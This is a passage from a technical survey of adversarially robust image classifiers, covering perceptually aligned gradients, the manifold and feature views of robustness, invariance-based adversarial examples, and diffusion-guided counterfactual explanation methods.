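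‖∇f(x) − Pₓ∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖²

In the example, this share is 99% for the standard classifier and 1% for the robust one.

Srinivas and colleagues proved that a model has a small off-manifold share exactly when it is "off-manifold robust", meaning that the off-manifold part of random noise causes little of the noise's total effect on the output. This holds for very small noise, because the output then changes by the gradient times the noise. With larger noise, the curvature of the manifold also matters. The theorem does not explain why training would produce such a model.

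Srinivas and colleagues offer two arguments for this. The first is that some robust training methods penalise the squared length of the gradient, which is the sum of an on-manifold and an off-manifold term. Only the on-manifold term conflicts with classifying the training images correctly, so the off-manifold term is easier to reduce. The second concerns linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. The weights of such a model are a weighted sum of the training images, so if the images lie in a flat subspace, changes at right angles to it do not affect the score. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for deep networks.

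The geometric view also has to explain why an edit adds features of the target class rather than some other plausible change. Consider an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of each class. If the classes are equally common, its gradient is

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

The first term is the direction that makes the image more typical of class y. The sum averages these directions over all classes, weighting each class by its current probability. For a picture of a cougar with "cheetah" as the target, the difference between the two terms adds what cheetahs have and cougars lack. A background equally common in every class cancels out. However, the true probabilities are undefined for images off the manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues had to extend them using a slightly noisy version of the data. The ideal classifier's behaviour off the manifold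 depends on that choice.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels is called perceptually aligned when it looks like features of the class. Researchers use the term for two different properties, and a network can have one without the other. Some mean that a plot of the gradient shows the object in the photograph, and others mean that changing the image step by step along the gradient makes the target class appear.

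Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the effect is peculiar to adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ], with noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel value

Averaging makes it possible to prove that the classifier's prediction stays constant within some ℓ2 distance of the image. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1. They estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies and let the edits move up to an ℓ2 distance of 40, as Tsipras and colleagues had done. The edited photographs took on recognisable features of randomly chosen target classes, whereas edits made with a standard network looked like noise. With σ = 0.25 the features were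 scattered across the picture, and with σ = 1 they tended to form a single coherent object.

Adversarial training is therefore not necessary for aligned gradients, although the evidence is pictures judged by eye. This result fits the geometric view, because most directions in pixel space lead off the manifold and averaging over noise makes the classifier less sensitive to them. But the feature view explains it equally well, because noise hides faint patterns.

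In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) asked how much adversarial training the effect requires. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels. Even a budget of one level produced gradients that resembled the photograph, and large attacks on that network often turned one animal into another. The network lost no accuracy on unaltered images, scoring 90.95% compared with 90.88% after standard training. One would expect these results if training had mainly lowered b.

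*Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) cites these networks as evidence that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. The one-level network was less robust than the other adversarially trained networks, keeping only 4.5% accuracy against an eight-level attack, compared with 47.4% for the network trained at that budget. But it was much more robust than the standard network. Against a four-level attack, four times its own training budget, it kept 34.3% accuracy, while the standard network kept 0.01%.

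### Training the gradient directly

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question. They trained networks to have aligned gradients, without showing them any attacked images, and then measured their robustness. To the usual loss they added

λ · Σₜ [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ fₜ(x), g(x, t) ) ]

where fₜ is the score for class t and g(x, t) is the gradient they wanted the network to have. The cosine depends only on direction, so this term does not reward small gradients.

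They obtained g in several ways. The crudest was to pick one arbitrary training image for each class and point the gradient from x towards it. The most principled used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Subtracting the model's estimate of ∇ log p(x) from its estimate of ∇ log p(x | t) gives the gradient that a good classifier should have. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

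| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Pointing the gradients towards single, arbitrary pictures of a class, such as one picture of a truck, gave about three quarters of the ℓ2 robustness of adversarial training, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 14 points. One picture is a poor guide to what trucks look like, and much of the gain may come from suppressing everything else in the gradient, which requires no detailed concept of a truck.

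Ganz and colleagues also trained a small network on artificial two-dimensional data. The network classified every test point correctly whether or not its training included the gradient term. After standard training, the boundary ran close to the data, and a simple PGD attack reduced accuracy to 0%. With the gradient term, the boundary lay further away, and accuracy under attack was 75.5%. As in the two-direction example, two classifiers can agree on all the unperturbed data and still differ in robustness.

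These experiments used small images. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained Swin-B, a mid-sized transformer, on ImageNet. They penalised the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient, measured only on unaltered photographs. The resulting model was 51.6% accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than 90% of the 56.1% reached with adversarial training, and the two models were about equally accurate on unaltered images. The penalty only worked well with smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 reached 30.0% with GeLU, which is smooth, but 6.8% with ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

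Among existing models, the absolute values of the gradient add up to 3,892 on average for a standard Swin-B and 37 for an adversarially trained one. In standard models, the gradient tends to be larger in flat regions of the photograph than along edges, and the correlation between gradient size and edge strength on a logarithmic scale is about −0.45. With either adversarial training or the gradient penalty, the correlation is about +0.56, so the gradient tends to be larger along edges.

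Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a network to align its class gradients with the edges in each photograph, without penalising the size of the gradients. Its accuracy was 35.0% under AutoAttack and 76.8% on unaltered images. A photograph's edges are the same whichever class the gradient belongs to, so the extra term gave the network no information about what any class looks like. This favours the geometric view, but not decisively, since any of these penalties might also have pushed the network from faint patterns towards larger ones.

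### Measuring sensitivity on and off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues measured the two kinds of sensitivity separately. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to represent each CIFAR-10 image with 128 numbers. This gave them 128 on-manifold directions at each image, out of 3,072. They added random changes of a fixed size, either along these directions or at right angles to them, and recorded how much the classifier's output changed.

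With little or no robust training, ResNet-18s were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity (b in the example) fell steadily, while on-manifold sensitivity (a) stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity and accuracy also fell. Adversarial training, randomized smoothing and gradient penalties all produced this pattern.

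Srinivas and colleagues measured perceptual alignment by using LPIPS to compare each classifier's gradient with one from a diffusion model. Alignment rose with robustness, peaked while the networks were still accurate, and then declined. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, alignment and accuracy also declined in excessively robust models. Larger budgets therefore do not always make a classifier's gradients more meaningful.

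This is the most direct evidence for the geometric view, but it has two weaknesses. First, the changes were random, whereas a counterfactual edit follows the most effective direction the editing method can find. A network's prediction could become much harder to flip along that direction while its average response to random on-manifold changes stayed the same. Second, an autoencoder limited to 128 numbers is likely to discard faint patterns, including ones that predict the class. The measurement would then count those patterns as off-manifold, and the feature view also predicts that robust networks stop responding to them.

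### Recent work on robust gradients

Two theoretical papers from 2026 suggest that gradients can look meaningful for simpler reasons. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) studied networks that have too few training images to trace out a manifold. If the correct class leads by w·x + c near an image x, the nearest point where the answer changes is (w·x + c)/‖w‖ away. When c is limited relative to ‖w‖, this distance is greatest if w points in the direction of x. The most robust gradient is then a scaled copy of the image, which requires neither a manifold nor a concept of the class.

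A gradient that resembles the input is therefore weak evidence of good features. But this theory cannot explain edits that make a photograph look like the target class. If every class gradient were a multiple of the original photograph, following one would at first only change the brightness or contrast. The edits of Kaur and colleagues show that gradients in real robust networks are more class-specific.

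*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) explains why the gradients of robust networks are often close to zero at most pixels. For a linear model, training against ℓ∞ attacks in effect penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to push small weights to zero. Lunk and colleagues proved a related result for two-layer networks, using an objective that closely resembles adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the attack budget shrinks, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average sum of absolute gradient values plus a measure of complexity.

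These gradients thus look clean partly because of the norm used in the attack. The theorem resembles the geometric view in that the candidates are equally accurate and differ only in slope and complexity. However, it assumes that data occur throughout the input region, so there are no off-manifold directions to flatten.

Research on privacy provides separate evidence that gradients along the manifold carry usable information. A model inversion attack uses a classifier to reconstruct images like those it was trained on. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports that classifiers are more vulnerable when their loss gradients align better with the manifold of an image generator. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) links adversarial robustness to greater leakage and suggests that aligned gradients may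 be a reason.

### What flattening does not explain

Even the most robust networks confidently classify images that are nothing like photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with at least 90% probability. They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. They estimated about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Among 18 networks, the dimension fell as robustness rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust ones.

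Most of these images looked like noise, even those from robust networks. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable images, and only for a few classes, including horses, dogs and deer. Adversarial training may therefore flatten the response near photographs but not throughout pixel space, which would explain why edits that start from a photograph look better than images generated from noise. A high dimension count may partly reflect how little the noise had to change, because a network that accepts slightly altered noise will produce samples almost as varied as the starting noise.

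Salvatore and colleagues also point out that Stutz, Hein and Schiele found on-manifold adversarial examples in 2019. Flattening the off-manifold directions would not remove those examples.

The loss of accuracy is another problem for the pure geometric view. Changing b has no effect on real photographs, but MadryLab's ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 is 18 points less accurate on them than the standard version. Adversarial training at ordinary ImageNet budgets must therefore also change how a network responds on the manifold. The one-level CIFAR-10 network that lost no accuracy fits the two-direction example better than the robust ImageNet models do.

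The fixed-rule experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is even harder to reconcile with the geometric view. Networks in that experiment learned to classify photographs from the perturbations, which they could not have done if the perturbations contained only patterns that never vary in real photographs. A new network learned almost nothing from Nakkiran's attacks, which is closer to what the geometric view predicts.

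The two views are compatible if the manifold has some thickness. Photographs differ greatly in the shape of an animal and only slightly in faint textures, some of which predict the class (the non-robust features). Other pixel patterns hardly occur in photographs. An attacker can reverse the faint textures and add the rare patterns, so adversarial training should make the network less sensitive to both. The views still differ on large, visible changes. On the geometric view, a robust network responds to them much as a standard one does, whereas on the feature view it relies on them more.

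## The view that robust models ignore real differences between classes

A robust classifier's resistance to small edits may be partly a fault, though the feature view and the geometric view both treat it as an improvement. Adversarial training assumes that no change within the perturbation budget alters the true class. When a change does alter it, training rewards the network for keeping a label that is now wrong.

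### When the budget is too large

Suppose a change of length d turns a photograph of a cat into one that anyone would call a dog. A classifier that labels every image within distance ε of the original as a cat will also label the dog as a cat once ε reaches d. If both photographs are in the training set, training makes contradictory demands once ε reaches d/2, because the image halfway between them is then within ε of both and the network must label it as both a cat and a dog.

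Pixel distance is a poor guide to when this happens. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size is hardly visible. A classifier that withstands every change of that size has to miss the pineapple, while one that withstands only smaller changes may still fail on harmless larger ones. They proved that finding a distance without this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a distance would make it possible to label any image correctly by looking up its nearest neighbour.

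### Invariance-based adversarial examples

An invariance-based adversarial example is an image altered within the budget so that people assign it to a new class but the classifier keeps its old answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already argued that training against small perturbations makes networks more vulnerable to such images. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only dataset on which networks could then withstand large perturbations. Their attack does not use a classifier at all:

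1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training digits of other classes.
2. Rotate and shift the training digits slightly, which does not change what they show, and pick the one closest to the 8.
3. Change the 8 towards that digit within the budget. Under an ℓ0 budget, which limits the number of altered pixels, split the difference into clusters of pixels and apply only some of them.

Altering 20 of the 784 pixels turned one 3 into a 5. Forty people then labelled the altered images, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The last three columns of the table cover only the successful attacks.

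| Change to the digit | Attacks that changed people's answer | Standard network agrees with people | Network trained at ℓ∞ ε = 0.3 agrees | Network trained at ℓ2 ε = 2 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 19% |

The samples are small, since each row started from 100 digits. The standard network also missed many of the changes, but both robust networks did worse in every row. Editing by hand worked better than the automatic attack at the larger budget, 0.4. People saw a new digit in 88% of the hand edits at that budget and in 26% at 0.3.

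Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier that is provably robust on 87% of the MNIST test digits, meaning that no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4 can alter its correct answer. The proof is sound, but "correct" here means the original label, even if an edit changes which digit people see. On the 100 automatic edits at 0.4, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time and matched people's labels 63% of the time. On 50 hand edits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, which is about chance.

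The fault also extends beyond the training budget. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 was worse than a standard one at detecting changes of 0.3 or more, although one would expect its robustness to ordinary attacks to fade at that size. Counterfactual edits are usually much larger than the changes used in training, so if ImageNet models behave the same way, a robust classifier will sometimes keep its original prediction when a realistic edit has changed the class.

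Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because a feature can be robust and predictive without defining the class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, even under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, but adding bright pixels to a digit does not make it an 8. Patterns too large for an attacker to reverse are therefore not always the ones people use. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large perturbation budgets still did worse than a standard network.

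### Counterfactuals made without a classifier

A budget of 0.3 on MNIST is 19 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, and handwritten digits are unusually easy to turn into one another. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in colour photographs. Many methods for making counterfactuals rely on a robust classifier, which would bias them towards changes that robust classifiers are sensitive to. Yeats and colleagues used only a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step.

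Their model can estimate the noise with or without a target class such as "dog". As in the experiments of Ganz and colleagues, the difference between the two estimates stands in for a classifier's gradient. Exaggerating it makes the image more dog-like:

n̂ = (w + 1)·n(xₜ, y, t) − w·n(xₜ, t)

Here n is the estimated noise, xₜ is the partly denoised image at step t, y is the target class, and w is the strength of the exaggeration, which Yeats and colleagues set to 15. A second term pulls the image back towards the original photograph at every step. A Gaussian pull weakens as a pixel nears its original value. They preferred a pull of nearly constant strength, which removes small differences and leaves fewer, more concentrated changes.

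They took 10,000 training images each from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They edited each image twice towards each of the ten classes, including its own, which gave 200,000 edits per dataset. They compared standard wide residual networks with networks adversarially trained at ℓ2 budgets of up to 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on SVHN. A change of length 2.0 shifts each colour value by about 9 brightness levels if it is spread evenly over a whole CIFAR-10 image, or by about 29 levels, which can be easy to see, if it is confined to a 10-by-10 patch.

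The standard networks classified almost all the unaltered training images correctly. As the budget grew, the robust networks became more likely to misclassify training images with close counterfactuals, and less confident about them. These errors are not a failure to generalise, because the networks had trained on the same images. The average distance to an image's counterfactuals accounted for 39% of the variance in confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images also fell, from 93.1% for the standard network to 84.9% at a budget of 0.5 and 58.4% at 2.0.

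Robust networks did very poorly on edits that changed the class. They often gave the original label, even when they had classified the original photograph correctly. They were about as accurate on edits towards the image's own class as on the originals, so artefacts of the diffusion model are unlikely to explain the errors.

On SVHN, training collapsed at budgets of 0.5 or more. Many SVHN counterfactuals were at a distance of about 1 from their original images, so the perturbations allowed around an image and its counterfactual would begin to overlap at a budget of 0.5. Yeats and colleagues suggest that this overlap caused the collapse, but they did not test it.

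They conclude that some non-robust features are also meaningful, and that adversarial training makes networks ignore meaningful changes as well as meaningless ones. This contradicts the common description of non-robust features as patterns people cannot interpret, but it is compatible with the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which depends only on whether a small pixel change can reverse the feature.

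The weakness is that Yeats and colleagues checked the edits mainly with standard classifiers, which assigned most of the edited images to the target class. Faint, meaningless patterns would also change a standard classifier's prediction but not a robust one's, and in that case the robust classifier would be correct. The published samples show visible changes, but the study reports no human labels, and on SVHN the diffusion method sometimes failed. The correlation with confidence could also arise because ambiguous photographs are both hard to classify and easy to edit into another class. The study covers one architecture, one attack and one norm.

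Yeats and colleagues also edited images with robust networks and found that the edited images were farther from further diffusion counterfactuals than the original photographs were. Robust gradients therefore seem to move images well inside the target class, which may make the edits larger than a change of class requires.

### Are the usual budgets too large?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real classes are much farther apart than the usual perturbation budgets. For each training image, they found the nearest one from a different class.

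| Dataset | Typical ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Even with a budget of 4/255 (0.016), the distance on Restricted ImageNet is more than 11 times the budget.

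If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r by assigning each image to the class with the nearest member. An image moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, not from the data.

However, two classes can be closer together than their closest images in a dataset. In MNIST, the closest training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so by this theorem a classifier can be perfect at a budget of 0.3. But it would misclassify every edit within 0.3 that changed people's answer, including 26% of the hand edits. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) accepts that the classes are separated but points out that an image can still be closer to an image of another class than to one of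 its own.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions, and 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those, most of the human raters saw the same wrong class as the network. The attack therefore changed the class of almost 3% of the test set within this budget, even though the closest training images are 0.212 apart. The benchmark counts these cases as errors, although the network agreed with most of the raters. The true share could be higher, because the attack searched only for changes that fooled the network, not for changes of class that the network missed.

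Bartoldson and colleagues do not settle the question for ImageNet. The pineapple edit is more than six times as large as MadryLab's ℓ2 budget of 3. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a pattern that makes a cat look like a shower curtain print at 16/255, four times the usual ℓ∞ budget. Neither example was an attempt to find the smallest change that would make an image look like another class, and Restricted ImageNet's classes are too broad to measure how close two dog breeds are.

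The reply is more convincing for ℓ∞ budgets than for ℓ2 budgets. At 4/255, an attacker can change each pixel value by at most four levels, which is too little to redraw a marking. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, an attacker can change every value in a 10-by-10 pixel patch by 44 levels, which may be enough to alter a small detail that separates two similar species.

### How much of the accuracy gap this explains

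Later robust models have become both more accurate and more robust at the same budget, which would have been impossible if overlapping classes had forced the accuracy loss of the early ones. For ImageNet at 4/255, *VanillaBench* reports that the mean accuracy of robust models on unaltered images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. Part of this rise comes from better architectures, which have also improved standard models. The 30 robust models are on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same architectures after standard training. Individual results range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4, though some of the standard baselines use old training recipes, which makes the robust models look better.

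The change on CIFAR-10 is clearer. At 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues was about eight points less accurate than its standard counterpart. The much more robust network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.7%, within about two points of typical standard networks of a similar kind. It was larger and trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the original loss of accuracy was evidently avoidable.

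Overlap may matter more at larger budgets. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), adversarial training on ImageNet at 16/255 lowered the accuracy of three ResNets by 20 to 25 points. Choosing a separate budget for each image recovered at least 10 of those points. This would be expected if 16/255 is too large for some photographs but not others, but weaker adversarial training usually raises accuracy anyway.

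Training methods explain some of the remaining gap. Yang and colleagues found that robust networks did much better on training images than on test images, and that dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, narrowed the difference. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied CIFAR-10 images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack can flip with less than a tenth of the budget. Weakening the training attack on these images raised accuracy on unaltered photographs with almost no loss of robustness. Wang and colleagues think that full-strength attacks on such images add noise that complicates the decision boundary. Some of these images may also have close counterfactuals, and the result would then fit the overlap argument too.

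Overlap therefore probably explains little of the 8.5-point gap on ImageNet at 4/255, but it could explain more for models trained with larger ℓ2 budgets. Robust models can still ignore real differences when the gap is smaller. In Tramèr's comparison, the standard and robust MNIST networks all agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits, but the robust ones still missed most of the ℓ∞ edits that changed the digit.

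## How realistic edits are made, and where robust models enter the method

With a robust classifier, following the gradient of the target score is often enough to produce a recognisable edit. With a standard classifier, the method also needs something to keep the image realistic, such as a second, robust classifier, an image generator, or both. These additions make the edits look more realistic, but they also make them harder to interpret, because the features shown may not be the ones the standard classifier uses.

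### Editing the pixels directly

In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) made targeted edits under an ℓ2 budget, using 500 steps of a PGD variant with an adaptive step size. The standard network again produced only fine-grained noise, although its confidence in the target rose almost at once. With adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, cats gained pointed ears, deer gained antlers and cars gained wheels. Edits on Restricted ImageNet also showed features of the target class, but these were often misaligned, so the pictures looked synthetic.

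The gradient of the target class's log-probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1, so it gives the search little guidance once the classifier is confident. A little noise is enough to make a standard network confident, after which the gradient barely moves the image towards features such as ears or antlers. Noise raises a robust network's confidence much less, so the search continues until it produces visible features.

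Augustin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks, although robust near the training photographs, could be very confident that an unrelated image belonged to a class before any features of that class appeared. Their remedy, RATIO, adds a second kind of adversarial training that trains the network to give all classes equal probability anywhere near an unrelated image. With ε = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average top confidence on unrelated images from 55.2% to 33.9%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 94.0% to 93.5%.

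### Sparse edits

Boreiko and colleagues wanted edits that change the object and leave the background alone, which depends on the norm that defines the budget. Let wᵢ be the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to input i. If the classifier were linear, the best change under an ℓp budget would have size

|δᵢ| = min( rᵢ, c·|wᵢ|^(1/(p−1)) )

where rᵢ is the room left before the pixel value reaches its limit, and c is a constant that makes the total change fit the budget. Under ℓ2, the change is proportional to the gradient. Under ℓ1.5, it is proportional to the gradient's square, so an input with ten times the gradient of another changes 100 times as much. As p approaches 1, nearly all the change goes to the few inputs with the largest gradients.

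Edits made under ℓ2 altered the whole picture. On 2,048 images with outlined objects, only 57% of the change fell on the object. Edits made under ℓ1 gave single pixels extreme colours. The ℓ1.5 edits were a workable compromise. Participants in the user study judged 38.2% of them realistic, a somewhat higher share than for the ℓ2 edits, and found the ℓ1.5 and ℓ2 edits about equally likely to show meaningful features.

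PGD needs a projection back into the budget, and no efficient one exists for ℓ1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which avoids projections:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image x.
2. Use the formula above to find the image s within the budget that the gradient favours most.
3. Move part of the way towards it, to (1 − γ)x + γs.

Every image on the straight line between two permitted images is also permitted, so the search stays within the budget. Their version, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, shortens the step γ over time, and further when progress stalls. They ran it for 75 steps from each of five random starts.

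The kind of robust training also affected the edits. For ℓ2 edits that started from images outside the ImageNet distribution, FID was 60.3 with the standard ResNet-50, 34.9 with the ℓ∞-robust one and 22.8 with the ℓ2-robust one. On CIFAR-10, networks trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 gave unconvincing edits. Budgets from 0.25 to 0.75 gave edits that looked much alike, and artefacts increased again at 1.0.

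Boreiko and colleagues used these edits to find faults in what the robust model had learned. Edits towards "white shark" often added the bars of a cage, because many training photographs show the cages that protect divers. Edits towards "tench", which anglers like to hold up to the camera, added fingers and faces. Text in the edits towards "Granny Smith" had revealed the watermark bias: 90 of the 1,300 training photographs had watermarks, 53 of them from the same picture agency. Boreiko and colleagues then added that agency's watermark to the ImageNet test images. In the table, precision is the share of "Granny Smith" answers that were correct.

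| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, watermarked | Precision, original | Precision, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-norm robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% | 50.4% | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra images | 86.6% | 84.1% | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The standard networks had the same fault, and their precision fell further. Editing images directly with a standard network would have shown only noise, so in this case the robust network was useful for finding a problem in the data that affected all three networks.

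### Editing with a diffusion model

Pixel edits made with a robust model still contain artefacts. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* presents a method, DVCE, that leaves realism to a diffusion model. The model learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels, so information about the target class has to come from a classifier. An edit proceeds as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph x₀ until it is halfway to pure noise, at level t = 100 of 200. The noisy image is xₜ = √ᾱₜ·x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·n, where n is random noise and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases.
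2. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise as n̂, and solve the same equation for the predicted clean image: x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ)·n̂)/√ᾱₜ.
3. Give x̂₀ to the classifier, and compute the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to xₜ. Also compute the gradient of the ℓ1 distance between x̂₀ and the original photograph.
4. Take one denoising step, shifted towards a higher target probability and a smaller distance.
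5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

The shift in step 4 is the guidance. DVCE scales both gradients to length 1, weights them by 0.1 and 0.15, and then scales the result to the size of the image the diffusion model predicts. Without this scaling, the settings would need adjusting for each classifier, since standard networks have much larger gradients than robust ones. Starting from a higher noise level lets the model change the animal more but destroys more of the original picture.

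The classifier receives the predicted clean image because it was trained on clean photographs, and its gradients on a very noisy image would be of little use. Training a classifier on noisy images would avoid this problem, but the edit would then explain that classifier instead of the one under study.

The prediction of the clean image is poor at first, so the classifier guides the early steps using a rough, blurred picture. An error of 0.1 in the estimated noise becomes an error of 0.17 in the clean pixel value when ᾱₜ is 0.25, compared with 0.03 when ᾱₜ is 0.9.

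Twenty participants compared these edits with the ℓ1.5 pixel edits, both made with the multiple-norm robust ResNet-50. They saw meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of the diffusion edits and 48.4% of the pixel edits, but judged only 34.7% and 24.6%, respectively, to be realistic. An older diffusion method scored higher on realism, at 52.2%, partly because it sometimes barely changed the image. For example, 80% of participants found its edit of a siamang (a black gibbon) into a gorilla realistic, but only 20% saw meaningful gorilla features.

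### Cone projection

This procedure works for robust classifiers. With a standard Swin transformer, it raised the target class's probability but hardly changed the image, even though the classifier received a denoised image at every step. DVCE therefore adds a robust classifier to help.

Let s be the standard classifier's gradient and r the helper's, both for the target class. Cone projection replaces s with the projection of r onto a cone of directions within an angle α of s:

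- If the angle between r and s is at most α, use r.
- Otherwise, use (e·r)e, where e is the direction on the edge of the cone nearest to r.

The edge direction is

e = cos α · s/‖s‖ + sin α · r⊥/‖r⊥‖, with r⊥ = r − (r·s / s·s)·s

Here r⊥ is the part of the helper's gradient at right angles to s. DVCE uses α = 30°.

For a two-dimensional example, let the first direction be a faint pattern and the second be visible stripes. Suppose the standard gradient is s = (1, 0) and the helper's is r = (0, 1). They are 90° apart, so the second rule applies:

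- e = (cos 30°, sin 30°) = (0.866, 0.5)
- e·r = 0.5, so the projection is (0.433, 0.25)
- scaled to length 1, the step is (0.866, 0.5)

To a first approximation, this step raises the standard classifier's score 87% as fast as following s itself, and it also adds some stripes. The helper's score rises too, although the paper says it need not. Both scores rise whenever the gradients are less than 120° apart. At larger angles, the formula as written would point the step away from the target.

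The angle controls how much the helper contributes. When the DVCE team tried angles from 1° to 50° with a standard ConvNeXt, edits at 15° or less often showed no features of the target class, while edits at 30° or more always showed some. They chose 30° to stay as close as possible to the classifier being explained.

### Methods without a robust helper

Later methods use a generator to filter or restrict the standard classifier's gradient. ACE, from Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, runs an ordinary attack but puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Before each evaluation, the diffusion model adds a little noise to the image and removes it again. This wipes out most faint patterns, so the attack has to find a change that survives. If F is this filter, x the photograph and k the target class, the attack looks for the image x′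 that minimises

L(F(x′), k) + λ·d(x′, x)

where L is the classification loss and d is a distance. On the geometric view, the filter does from outside what adversarial training does to the weights: it blocks changes that leave the image manifold.

The filter also alters unrelated details, such as the hair in an edit meant to add a smile. ACE therefore marks the areas that changed most and restores the original photograph everywhere else, using the diffusion model to blend the two. It changed a standard ResNet-50's prediction in 81% of edits between zebras and sorrels, 95% between cheetahs and cougars, and 97% between two breeds of cat. With a distance measure that favours sparser changes, the rates were 47%, 77% and 85%.

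In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) edit a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns back into pixels. Following the classifier's gradient alone in the compressed space still gave invisible changes, so they added a diffusion model and took a reference direction from it, using the same difference between two noise estimates as Yeats and colleagues. At each position in the compressed image, they keep the classifier's gradient if it lies within a set angle of the reference and otherwise set it to zero.

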